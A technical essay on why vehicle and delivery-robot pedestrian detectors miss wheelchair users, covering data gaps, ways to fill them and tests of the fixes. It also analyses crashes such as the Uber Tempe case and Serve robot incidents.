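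Rarity is still an imperfect guide because statues, costumes and reflections are also rare, so reviewers have to discard many irrelevant results. If the network's features don't distinguish a wheelchair from a bicycle or a walker, the wheelchair user won't appear rare. Mining that starts from the detector's boxes also misses anyone the detector doesn't draw a box around, so a developer may need candidates from a second detector or from lidar.

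### Finding groups that are absent from the data

If a test set contains no wheelchair users, searching the data can't reveal them as a group, whatever clustering method is used. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also note that a predefined list of attributes may be incomplete. The idea to look for a group missing from the data has to come from outside the dataset.

Disabled people are the most direct source of information about who is missing. Treviranus knew how her friend moved because they were friends, and a word search or a few hours of street footage would probably not have suggested it. Tyson (2025), in *When We Say “Safe Vehicles”*, a talk for the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund, urges developers to ask who is in their training data, form relationships with disability organisations and hire disabled people. She suggests a seated pedestrian moving backwards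 as a test case. She adds that disabled people can advise on which personal data developers should not collect.

Consultation works best before the label list is final, when adding a category takes almost no work. But its results depend on whom the developer asks. Someone who uses a powered wheelchair may not think of problems that affect people who push theirs with their feet, so one adviser can't represent everyone who uses a mobility aid.

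Incident reports can reveal cases that neither developers nor advisers expected, but often only after someone has been harmed or put in danger. If the report form offers only "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a collision with a wheelchair user is filed under one of them and can't be told apart from the other cases, as in a dataset with the same two labels. Reports of near misses and blocked routes are valuable because the vehicle may record nothing unusual, such as when the delivery robot in Pittsburgh blocked a kerb ramp while waiting.

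A company with many cars on the road can search its recordings for a missing group once someone has named that group. An image-text network such as CLIP converts the recorded images and a query, such as "person in a wheelchair crossing a street", into lists of numbers, which are used to rank the images by similarity to the query. Suppose the recordings show 1.5 million people, including about 1,000 wheelchair users. A reviewer who looked at 5,000 people at random would find about three wheelchair users. If the search placed 800 of the 1,000 among its top 5,000 results, the reviewer would find 800 with the same amount of work.

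The images found this way are not a random sample. The network will probably rank clear daytime views of typical wheelchairs above dark or partly hidden ones, so a detector tested only on the top results may look better than it is. Adding queries for night, rain and different kinds of wheelchair would reduce this bias, as would checking some lower-ranked results.

Some groups are also hard to find in still images. A single frame of Treviranus's friend might show only a wheelchair user looking over her shoulder. To find others who travel as she does, a developer would have to search sequences of frames for wheelchair users moving backward.

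## How the gaps are closed

Once a developer knows that a dataset lacks labeled wheelchair users, the easiest remedy is to label any who already appear in its images. If there are none, the developer needs new images, either filmed or generated. Changes to the training procedure help only once the dataset has labeled examples, because they work by giving those examples more weight.

### Labelling people who are already there

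Adding a bounding box makes a wheelchair user a training example of a pedestrian instead of background. In the two-signal detector described earlier, this change alone raised a wheelchair user's score from −1 to 1. To find unlabelled people, a developer can run a detector on the training images with a very low confidence threshold and have annotators check every box that matches no label. In *WheelPose*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2024) retrained a detector on generated images of wheelchair users, and it then detected a wheelchair user whom annotators had missed, pictured on a poster in the background. Annotators still have to check such detections, because some are only pictures of people, for which a car does not need to brake.

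*DiverSim*, a paper on a pedestrian simulator, mentions MIAP, a project that labelled people in a large photo collection with attributes such as perceived gender and age. The closest estimate of how much restoring labels might help comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues, who deleted labels at random. Relabelling a whole missing group could have a quite different effect.

Relabelling can't add people to a dataset, so a detector would still learn from only the few wheelchair users who were filmed. The new bounding boxes must also follow the dataset's existing rule on whether to include the wheelchair, or the detector will train on inconsistent labels.

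### Filming wheelchair users

Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues filmed 34 volunteers at a crossing on their university campus for *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset to Improve Traffic Safety*, published in 2023. The volunteers used wheelchairs, rollators (wheeled walkers), crutches and canes, and the cameras were at the height of a traffic light. The team labelled one frame every four seconds, giving 12,186 frames with 5,985 boxes around wheelchair users, about twelve times as many such boxes as in nuScenes.

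None of the volunteers had a disability, for privacy reasons. Mohr and colleagues wanted to publish the images without blurring anyone, since a detector could learn to treat a blurred patch as a sign of a person. Privacy concerns also made it hard to film at rehabilitation centres. The volunteers don't move like people who use a wheelchair every day, so Mohr and colleagues warn against using the footage to analyse movement.

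After training, four sizes of YOLOv5, a single-stage detector, missed 2.4% to 2.7% of wheelchair users in the test set, compared with 4.8% to 7.1% of people without aids. The test was easy, because the training and test images show the same crossing on the same three days, and some volunteers may appear in both. Some of the people on foot were also small figures on the far side of the road.

A detector with a separate class for each mobility aid can miss a person when only the type of aid is uncertain. Suppose it gives someone 0.35 for "wheelchair" and 0.30 for "rollator". Both scores are below the researchers' threshold of 0.4, so the detector drops the person. Mohr and colleagues therefore trained a second set of detectors that also score a general "person" class as a fallback.

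| Detector size | False alarms without fallback | False alarms with fallback | Missed people without fallback | Missed people with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 430 | 146 | 255 | 295 |
| Medium | 440 | 278 | 312 | 206 |
| Large | 440 | 274 | 312 | 232 |
| Extra large | 609 | 226 | 227 | 264 |

False alarms fell by 37% to 66%. The paper states that misses fell too, but its figures show them rising for the small and extra large detectors. The medium and large detectors have identical figures for every class without the fallback, which suggests a copying error. The improvement in misses is therefore uncertain for one of these two detectors.

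Paying wheelchair users to take part would give a developer's dataset realistic movement, and more variety if they brought their own chairs. Ahmed and colleagues' list of chair types could guide recruitment. It distinguishes standard manual chairs, sports chairs with angled wheels, transport chairs that someone else pushes, tilting chairs, extra-wide chairs and two kinds of powered chair. The list doesn't cover how people move, so a recruiter should also look for people who push with their feet or travel backwards.

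Participants need fair pay and a practical way to take part. Huang and colleagues paid 13 wheelchair users $20 an hour to review their animations, and ran the study online so that nobody had to travel. Filming has to happen in person, so a developer would have to provide accessible transport or go to the participants. Developers should ask for consent to training and publication separately, because someone may agree to only one. They should also explain that they can delete a person's footage on request, but that a detector already trained on it will stay the same until someone retrains it.

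Privacy rules can create a gap. Ahmed and colleagues rejected 116 candidate photographs for their test set because the photographs showed children. This was a reasonable precaution, but it means researchers can learn little from the set about how well detectors detect children who use wheelchairs.

Ni and colleagues used thermal cameras, which protect people's privacy. The weather changes how strongly people stand out in thermal images, so the researchers spread their recordings fairly evenly over the seasons. Their detector reached an average precision (AP) of 89.9 on large objects and 71.5 on smaller ones. The test images were a fifth of the collection and came from the same intersection as the training images, so the scores don't show how well the detector would work elsewhere. The images lack colour and fine texture, so they would be of limited use for training detectors that rely on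 a car's ordinary cameras.

### Generating wheelchair users

*DiverSim* describes a real dataset fully balanced by gender, age, ethnicity and mobility needs as extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain. A simulator can produce any mixture. WheelPose generates images of wheelchair users to train pose-estimation models, which detect people and locate their joints. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers selected 100 recorded human motions, leaving out those with a lot of leg movement. They also wrote a description of each motion, from which a text-to-motion model generated a second set of 100.
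2. A program seats each figure by fixing its legs to a wheelchair, then varies the leg joints by up to 10 degrees to imitate small movements.
3. Wheelchair users rate how easily they could perform each motion and how often they do so.
4. A game engine places the figures in front of a background with random lighting, camera angles and obstructions, and records the exact position of every box and joint.

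An ordinary desktop computer produced 70,000 labelled images in about 12 hours. The test set consisted of 2,464 real images from 84 YouTube videos.

| Further training | Box AP | Box AP at IoU 0.5 | Box AP at IoU 0.75 | Joint AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 71.5 | 28.5 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 63.6 | 25.1 | 53.3 |
| Synthetic wheelchair users | 69.5 | 90.8 | 82.8 | 67.9 |

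Box AP almost doubled, but much of the gain came from better-placed boxes. The original model often found a wheelchair user but cut off part of the body, which counts as correct at an IoU of 0.5 and wrong at 0.75. AP rose 19 points at the lower threshold and 54 at the higher one. For a car, finding someone it had missed matters much more than improving the box around someone it had already found.

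The second row of the table comes close to the controlled experiment proposed earlier. Synthetic people without wheelchairs made the model worse, while the simplest WheelPose set, with the same human figures and backgrounds, raised box AP to 68.7. So the extra images alone can't explain the gain. Besides the wheelchairs, the two sets differ in the figures' motions and the generator version, and neither model started from data known to lack wheelchair users.

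Several limits matter for street use. The videos show activities such as talking, basketball and dancing. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained model got worse at finding people on foot. AP for the smallest people in the images was only 3.2. The scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers reported the best of 30 passes through the training images and apparently used the test images to choose it.

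Review by wheelchair users had little measurable effect on the scores. Dropping the tenth of the generated motions that reviewers rated lowest gave a box AP of 69.4, compared with 69.0 after dropping a random tenth. Changing only the random seed moved the final model's score by up to 0.2, so the difference could be chance. Reviewers also pointed out missing motions, such as clapping and typing, but the reviewers all had spinal cord injuries, so they did not represent every wheelchair user. Because the pipeline fixes the feet in place, it can't generate anyone who pushes a chair backwards with their feet, as Treviranus's friend does.

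More realistic images did not always improve detection. Using real photographs as backgrounds lowered box AP from 68.7 to 64.4, while computer-generated rooms raised it to 69.8. Synthetic data can also make detection worse. When Zhang and colleagues trained the COCO detector only on simulated streets, it got worse on real images.

### Editing real photographs

Image editing keeps the real street and changes only the person. *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs* (2026) favours models that edit photographs according to written instructions, since images from game engines often differ too much from real ones. It notes that earlier text-to-image methods struggled to preserve a person's identity when their posture changed greatly, such as from standing to running.

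An editing model could redraw a walking pedestrian as a wheelchair user in the same spot and the same light. If both versions were labelled "pedestrian", any detector that relies on legs would have a higher loss during training. Ordinary image augmentation can't replace such edits. *ReSAGE-PAR* (2026) points out that techniques such as erasing random patches leave the meaning of an image largely unchanged, so they offer little control over rare combinations of attributes.

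*Enhancing Zero-Shot Pedestrian Attribute Recognition with Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports modest gains from synthetic data, of 1% to 4% over popular augmentation methods, in recognising pedestrians' attributes, such as their clothing. Detecting wheelchair users is a related but different task, and could benefit more or less.

Edited images can also mislead a detector. If the developer redraws only wheelchair users, traces of the editing will always appear with a person, and the detector may learn to rely on those traces. Redrawing some walking pedestrians in their original posture, along with some empty patches of street, would remove that correlation.

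### Giving rare examples more weight

When a dataset contains a few wheelchair users, a developer can give them more weight by oversampling, which means showing their images more often during training. In the two-signal detector, with wheelchair users as 0.1% of the examples, each would have to appear about 400 times as often to balance the other examples' effect on the leg weight. That much repetition may only lead a large network to memorise particular chairs. Ni and colleagues rejected oversampling for this reason, and they rejected undersampling the common classes because it discards data.

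They used a form of focal loss instead, which reduces the weight of examples the detector already gets right. A common version multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer. An example with $p=0.9$ then keeps 1% of its usual loss, and one with $p=0.2$ keeps 64%. The change raised AP averaged over twelve classes from 88.7 to 89.1, so it is unclear whether wheelchair users benefited. As explained earlier, focal loss can do harm if some wheelchair users are unlabelled.

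Worst-group training, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaces the overall average loss with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_w\ \max_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(w)$$

One method trains the network to reduce the average loss of whichever group has the highest. If the average loss is 0.1 for walkers and 1.5 for wheelchair users, training focuses on reducing the loss for wheelchair users, however few they are. With this method, Sagawa and colleagues improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. Large networks also needed strong limits on their weights or an early end to training. Otherwise they fitted every training example, which left no group with a high training loss for the method to reduce.

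Retraining only the last layer takes less compute than retraining the whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson kept a trained network's features and retrained its final layer on a small dataset with balanced groups. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks. It works when the network has already learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight, as with the head-and-torso signal in the two-signal detector.

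None of these methods can help a group with no examples. Oversampling would have no images to repeat, and reweighting would have no losses to multiply. In worst-group training, $n_g$ would be zero, so the group would have no loss to compare with those of other groups. Last-layer retraining also needs examples from the group, although a few can be enough.

Both papers tested classifiers, not detectors. A detector must also propose a box around each person, and a better final layer won't help it find people for whom it proposes no box. A developer would need to test whether either method improves a detector's recall on wheelchair users, and might also have to retrain the part that proposes boxes.

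### Whether broad pre-training is enough

An open-vocabulary detector may have learned from many captioned pictures of wheelchairs even if the developer's street images show none. The large version of *VL-DINO* (2026) scored 50.0 AP on COCO without training on COCO's images. It also scored 41.8 AP on the rare classes of LVIS, which has more than a thousand object classes. Current detectors can therefore find many things that seldom appear in labelled data.

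These scores don't show how well such a detector finds wheelchair users. Wheelchair users belong to the class "person", which is so common that missing most of them would barely change the class's AP. The score for rare objects might show that a detector recognises wheelchairs, but a car also has to detect whether someone is sitting in one.

The wording of the prompt could also matter, so a developer should compare "pedestrian" with "person" and "person in a wheelchair". Even a very low confidence threshold may not prevent missed detections. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Grounding DINO missed some generated objects at a threshold of 0.1.

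Broad pre-training probably helps, since X-World's COCO detector did much better on wheelchair users than its Cityscapes detector. But the COCO detector still had a large gap, and no result so far shows that newer models close it on their own. For now, open-vocabulary detectors seem most useful for finding unlabelled wheelchair users for annotators to check, where speed matters less than it does in a moving car.

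### Shortcuts that a repair can create

After training on WheelPose's images, the model sometimes detected people in empty wheelchairs. It also drew legs on people who had none, and a shopping trolley could disturb its estimate of a wheelchair user's pose. Huang and colleagues show examples of these errors but don't count them. The training images make such errors likely, because every wheelchair had someone in it, every figure had two legs, and all the wheelchairs were the same design in different sizes.

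| What the new images have in common | Shortcut the detector may learn | Images that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Every wheelchair is occupied | A wheelchair means a person | Empty wheelchairs with no person label |
| All the chairs are one model | Only that design indicates a wheelchair user | Many makes and types of chair |
| All wheelchair users are at one site | The site or camera angle indicates a wheelchair user | People on foot there, and wheelchair users elsewhere |
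| Someone is pushing every chair | A wheelchair user has a companion | People who travel alone |

Using a single chair model can probably make detection worse, since X-World's scores were lower on new wheelchair designs. Liu and colleagues included people pushing empty wheelchairs in PMMA, which helps a detector learn to tell an occupied chair from an empty one. Occupancy is easy to label correctly. Two annotators working for Ahmed and colleagues agreed on all 102 images they both checked. An empty wheelchair in the road is still an obstacle, so a developer should give it its own class or leave it to the car's general obstacle detection.

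### A worked acceptance check

Suppose a developer has added wheelchair users to the training data and wants 95% confidence that the detector now finds at least 95% of them. Each test case is one person crossing one street. The detector passes a case if it marks the person in at least 90% of the frames in which they are 10 to 40 metres away, and never misses them for more than two frames in a row. The developer fixes these rules and the detector's confidence threshold before the test.

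The sample-size rule from earlier gives 59 cases if the detector is allowed no misses. Such a small test would reject many good detectors, so a larger test that allows some misses is better.

| Misses allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a detector with 98% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |
| 9 | 311 | 90% |

The developer chooses 311 cases and recruits 311 wheelchair users. Paying each person $20 an hour for two hours would cost $12,440, plus transport and staff. The developer could recruit fewer people and have each cross more than once, but if the correlation between one person's two crossings is 0.5, it would take 234 people crossing twice to provide about as much information as 311 crossing once.

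No participant, chair model or street in the test may appear in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues show how difficult this is to ensure with photographs from the web. They put images in the same set if the images had the same uploader or source page, or looked very similar, but the same chair could still end up in two sets if different people had photographed it. With paid participants, the developer can record each chair's make and model.

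The developer should also look at each type of wheelchair use separately. If a quarter of the cases, about 78, are people who push with their feet, the detector could miss nine of them, or 12%, and still pass. A separate limit on misses for each type would prevent this. Comparing partly hidden people with fully visible ones requires a precise definition of occlusion, because Ahmed and colleagues' annotators agreed on it hardly more often than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.05).

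Two further tests check for side effects. Recall on people on foot should not fall by more than a margin set in advance. The detector should also be tested on at least 59 different empty wheelchairs in varied places, and it should detect no one in any of them. That result would show with 95% confidence that it detects a person in fewer than 5% of empty wheelchairs. The same test should be run on bicycles and shopping trolleys.

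If the detector fails, the developer can retrain it but needs new participants for the next attempt. A detector with exactly 95% recall has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. With five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 23%, so the developer should also limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

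## When a missed person leads to a collision

A car whose camera detector misses a wheelchair user can still avoid a collision if another sensor detects an obstacle ahead. Lidar and radar can measure the distance to an object even if software cannot identify it, so developers can program the car to brake for anything solid. This does not always work, so low recall on wheelchair users can still put them in danger.

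### Braking for anything solid

Class-independent obstacle detection finds objects by their position and ignores what kind of object they are. A simple version for lidar has four steps:

1. The sensor sends out laser pulses and records the position of every point that reflects one.
2. A program removes the points that lie on the road surface.
3. It groups points that are close together and treats each group as an object.
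4. It follows each group from scan to scan, estimates its speed, and brakes if the group is in the car's path or about to enter it.

None of these steps needs training images, so a dataset without wheelchair users doesn't affect them. Sitting down also makes little difference to how many pulses hit a person. If neighbouring pulses were 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically, and people were solid rectangles, about 15 pulses would land on a wheelchair user 0.7 metres wide and 1.3 metres tall at 50 metres, and about 14 on a standing person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall.

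At 100 metres, only about four pulses would land on either of them, so the developer has to decide the minimum number of points that counts as an object. A low minimum lets the car detect people sooner, but it also makes the car pick up exhaust steam and plastic bags, and a car that brakes hard for those may be hit from behind.

Some solid things also escape detection. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because faulty software had made them crash into chains, gates and other barriers. 404 Media reported that a delivery robot from Serve Robotics drove through a glass bus shelter in Chicago. Such robots have trouble sensing clear glass, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, and Serve responded to the crash by making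 its robots slow down near shelters. A wheelchair user is neither thin nor transparent, so these failures are weak evidence of how well lidar would detect one, but they show that developers have not fully reached the goal of detecting "anything solid."

Many vehicles have no lidar. Tesla's cars rely mainly on cameras, and most ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking use a camera, a radar or both. A developer can train a network to estimate from camera images which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, without identifying what occupies them. But that network also learns from examples, so a gap in those examples could affect it too.

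### What the class adds

Detecting an obstacle is enough if it is already in the car's path and the car has room to stop. People crossing a street usually start outside that path. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (34 mph) and a wheelchair user is 45 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, moving towards the car's path at 1.3 metres per second. They reach it after 2.3 seconds, when the car is about 10 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs

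$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{15^2}{2\times 7}\approx 16\text{ metres}$$

to stop. If it waits until the person is in its path, it hits them at about 20 mph. If it predicts the crossing at the start, it has 45 metres.

A program can make that prediction without classifying the object. It can calculate a speed and direction from two positions and the time between them, then assume that the object will keep moving the same way. This works less well for someone waiting at the kerb, whose speed is zero. A car should pass a stationary person more slowly and with more room than it would pass a post, so the program has to distinguish between them.

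A Waymo car made this kind of prediction before a fatal crash in Dallas. According to EVwire, the car was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected a pedestrian some 46 metres ahead who had stepped into the road on the far side. It began to slow because he might cross into its lane. Another vehicle then struck him and threw him into the Waymo's path, and he later died. The police said nobody was at fault. The early braking did not save him, but a rule that brakes only for objects in the car's own path would not have slowed the car at all while he was still on the other side of the road.

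### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, had lidar, radar and cameras, and the road had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the recorded data to reconstruct how the system had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

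| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
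| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

Radar detected her first, and lidar made the later classifications. The system therefore registered her as something solid more than five seconds before the crash and tracked her until the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

The car had time to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was travelling at about 45 mph and was 74 metres from where it would hit her. Uber's settings capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so reaching full strength took 1.4 seconds. The car would have covered about 26 metres during the build-up and another 16 before it stopped, or 42 in all, ignoring any delay in the brakes. It could still have stopped if braking had begun about two seconds before impact, but at that point the system's latest prediction was that she was a bicycle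 travelling along the next lane.

Two design choices turned the unstable classification into a wrong prediction. First, whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. In a tenth of a second, someone walking at 1.3 metres per second moves 13 centimetres, which is hard to tell from the laser hitting a different part of the body. After each change, the system therefore had almost no data for estimating her movement. Second, the system used the class to predict the object's goal. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the traffic. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

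The NTSB also writes that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians, but a more detailed passage in the same report qualifies this. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, though it could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Consistently classifying Herzberg as a pedestrian might therefore have helped her even with these rules.

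The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber, worried about false alarms, had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only reduce the severity. The human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

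Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because braking 1.4 seconds before impact gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, so the true rate of avoidance might have been lower.

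This crash undermines the idea that lidar makes classification errors harmless, but it doesn't show that they must be dangerous. A system that kept Herzberg's earlier positions and extrapolated her path in a straight line could have predicted the crossing without classifying her correctly. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its class changes. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's claim covers both better classification and better tracking, so we can't tell from it how much either would have helped alone.

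The NTSB did not mention training data in its findings, so the crash is not evidence that Uber's data lacked people pushing bicycles. The crash is indirectly relevant to wheelchair users because X-World's detectors confused wheelchairs with two-wheeled vehicles. If a system followed Uber's original rules and switched between labeling a wheelchair user "pedestrian" and "bicycle", it would lose that person's tracking history in the same way.

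Uber's vehicles had driven this test route about 50,000 times before the crash. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch of road in one day, and a nearby concert had probably raised the numbers. People must rarely have crossed there with a bicycle, so even 50,000 trips may have given Uber few chances to find the problem.

### A wheelchair user chasing a duck

*For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) describes a happier case, in which a self-driving car came across an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the street with a broom. The car stopped and "refused to go farther". John Krafcik, who headed the project, later told a conference that she had been riding in rough figures of eight. WardsAuto reports him saying that nobody had written code for such a scene, but that the car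 waited until the way was clear and then drove on.

These versions differ slightly, since Johnson doesn't mention that the car continued by itself. They agree on the wheelchair, the broom and the duck, and the encounter almost certainly happened. But both accounts ultimately depend on Google, and neither includes sensor data.

Google presented the encounter as a success for general obstacle detection. According to Engage Web, a marketing blog that summarised one of the company's monthly reports, Google gave its cars the ability to detect unfamiliar objects as well as other road users, rather than teaching them how to handle specific incidents like this one. That ability would explain why the car stopped, but the car might also have stopped because it recognised the woman as a person. The published accounts don't describe how the car classified her.

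It was also an easier case than Tempe. The woman was already in the road, moving about in a small area, so stopping was the right response however the car classified her. The harder case is a wheelchair user who is still outside the car's path when the car has to start braking.

### When stopping is the wrong response

A stationary robot can be a hazard on a pavement. In the 2019 Pittsburgh incident described earlier, a delivery robot waiting on a kerb ramp left a wheelchair user stuck in the road. Nobody showed that the robot had failed to detect her. It may have detected her but still blocked the ramp because its developers had not programmed it to keep ramps clear, in which case more training images of wheelchair users would not have fixed the problem.

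On 12 September 2025 in West Hollywood, a Serve delivery robot repeatedly moved into the way of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then cut across in front of him and stopped, and his scooter ran into it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports the company's explanation that a system meant to predict where pedestrians intend to go, and to give way to them, had instead put the robot in his path. The robot then sensed a pedestrian close by and came to a full stop, its fail-safe response, as Chaney was accelerating to get round it.

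On this account, the robot detected him but predicted his movement wrongly. The company did not say why. A program that had learned mostly from people on foot might misjudge a scooter, which can't step sideways and needs more room to turn, but this is a guess that only the company's data could test. According to ABC7's *Delivery robot collides with man with cerebral palsy on mobility scooter* (2025), Chaney also said that the robot backed into him after the first impact, but the company's statement mentions only the full stop.

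Stopping is a reasonable default when a robot is unsure, but it can cause a collision if the robot is in someone's path. It seems to have done no harm when one of Serve's robots froze in front of a pet baby goat, an incident a company co-founder described at a conference (Fortune, 2025). But a scooter travelling at 4 mph covers about 1.8 metres per second. If a robot cuts across and stops one metre ahead, the rider has little more than half a second to react and brake.

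It is unclear how often delivery robots obstruct wheelchair users. Critics say the robots block them, but the manager of Santa Monica's robot programme told Tu in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints were infrequent. The only operator there runs 50 to 100 robots. Complaints are also a poor measure, because someone who has to turn back at a blocked ramp may not know whom to tell. The question will matter more if the number of robots grows as expected. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* cites a forecast of 559,000 automated urban delivery vehicles worldwide by 2035, up from 28,000 in 2025.

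### What robotaxi crashes can tell us

There seems to be no published report of a robotaxi hitting a wheelchair user. This is weak evidence of safety, because such collisions would be rare even if the cars were bad at detecting wheelchair users. Suppose robotaxis have hit 50 pedestrians, one pedestrian in 1,500 uses a wheelchair, and wheelchair users are 20 times as likely as others to be hit. We would then expect about 0.67 wheelchair users among the 50, with a roughly even chance of none.

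A crash involving a child shows how much a short delay can matter. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing a street away from any crosswalk in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's statement, quoted in Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), says the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind a tall SUV and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The police reported no injuries, while federal regulators reported minor ones.

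If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it lost that speed over a little under 4 metres, a distance a car covers in half a second at 17 mph. If the system had needed half a second longer to identify the object as a person, the car would have hit the child at nearly full speed. A wheelchair user is often no taller than a nine-year-old, and a parked SUV would hide both until the last moment. Braking for any solid object that appears in the car's path protects people in such cases, because the car has no time to wait for a confident classification.

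Waymo also says an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That figure comes from the company's own model of human drivers, and a driver who knew children were arriving at school might already have been going more slowly.

### Official tests and the risk on the road

Official braking tests do little to fill the gap in crash evidence, because their pedestrian dummies represent people on foot. The American rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, specified adult and child pedestrian dummies when the government issued it in 2024. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, used adult and child dummies in its 2023 protocol, along with a cyclist and a motorcyclist. A car could do well in both tests without having to brake for a wheelchair user.

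To add a wheelchair user to their tests, test organisations would need a dummy that produces the same sensor readings every time and that a car can hit without damage. A real wheelchair has a metal frame, which may reflect radar far more strongly than a person does, so a foam copy could be harder or easier to detect than a wheelchair user on the street. The organisations would also have to choose which chairs to represent, since X-World's detector did worse on designs it had not trained on.

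Wheelchair users already face a higher risk from human drivers than other pedestrians do. *Disparities in Road Crash Mortality among Pedestrians Using Wheelchairs in the USA* (Kraemer and Benton, 2015) estimated that 2.07 per 100,000 wheelchair users died each year as pedestrians in road crashes between 2006 and 2012. This was 36% higher than the pedestrian death rate for the whole population. In about three quarters of the fatal crashes, there was no sign that the driver had tried to avoid the collision.

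Because official records can miss wheelchair users, the researchers combined a federal crash database with news reports and used the overlap to estimate how many deaths appeared in neither. In the simplest form of this method, if one source lists $n_1$ deaths, the other lists $n_2$ and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}$$

For example, if 100 deaths are in the database, 80 are in the news and 40 are in both, the estimate is 200, although the two sources together include only 140 deaths. The method assumes that appearing in one source doesn't make a death more likely to appear in the other. If it does, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

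The death rate is per person, not per journey, so if wheelchair users cross fewer streets than other people, their risk at each crossing is more than 36% higher.
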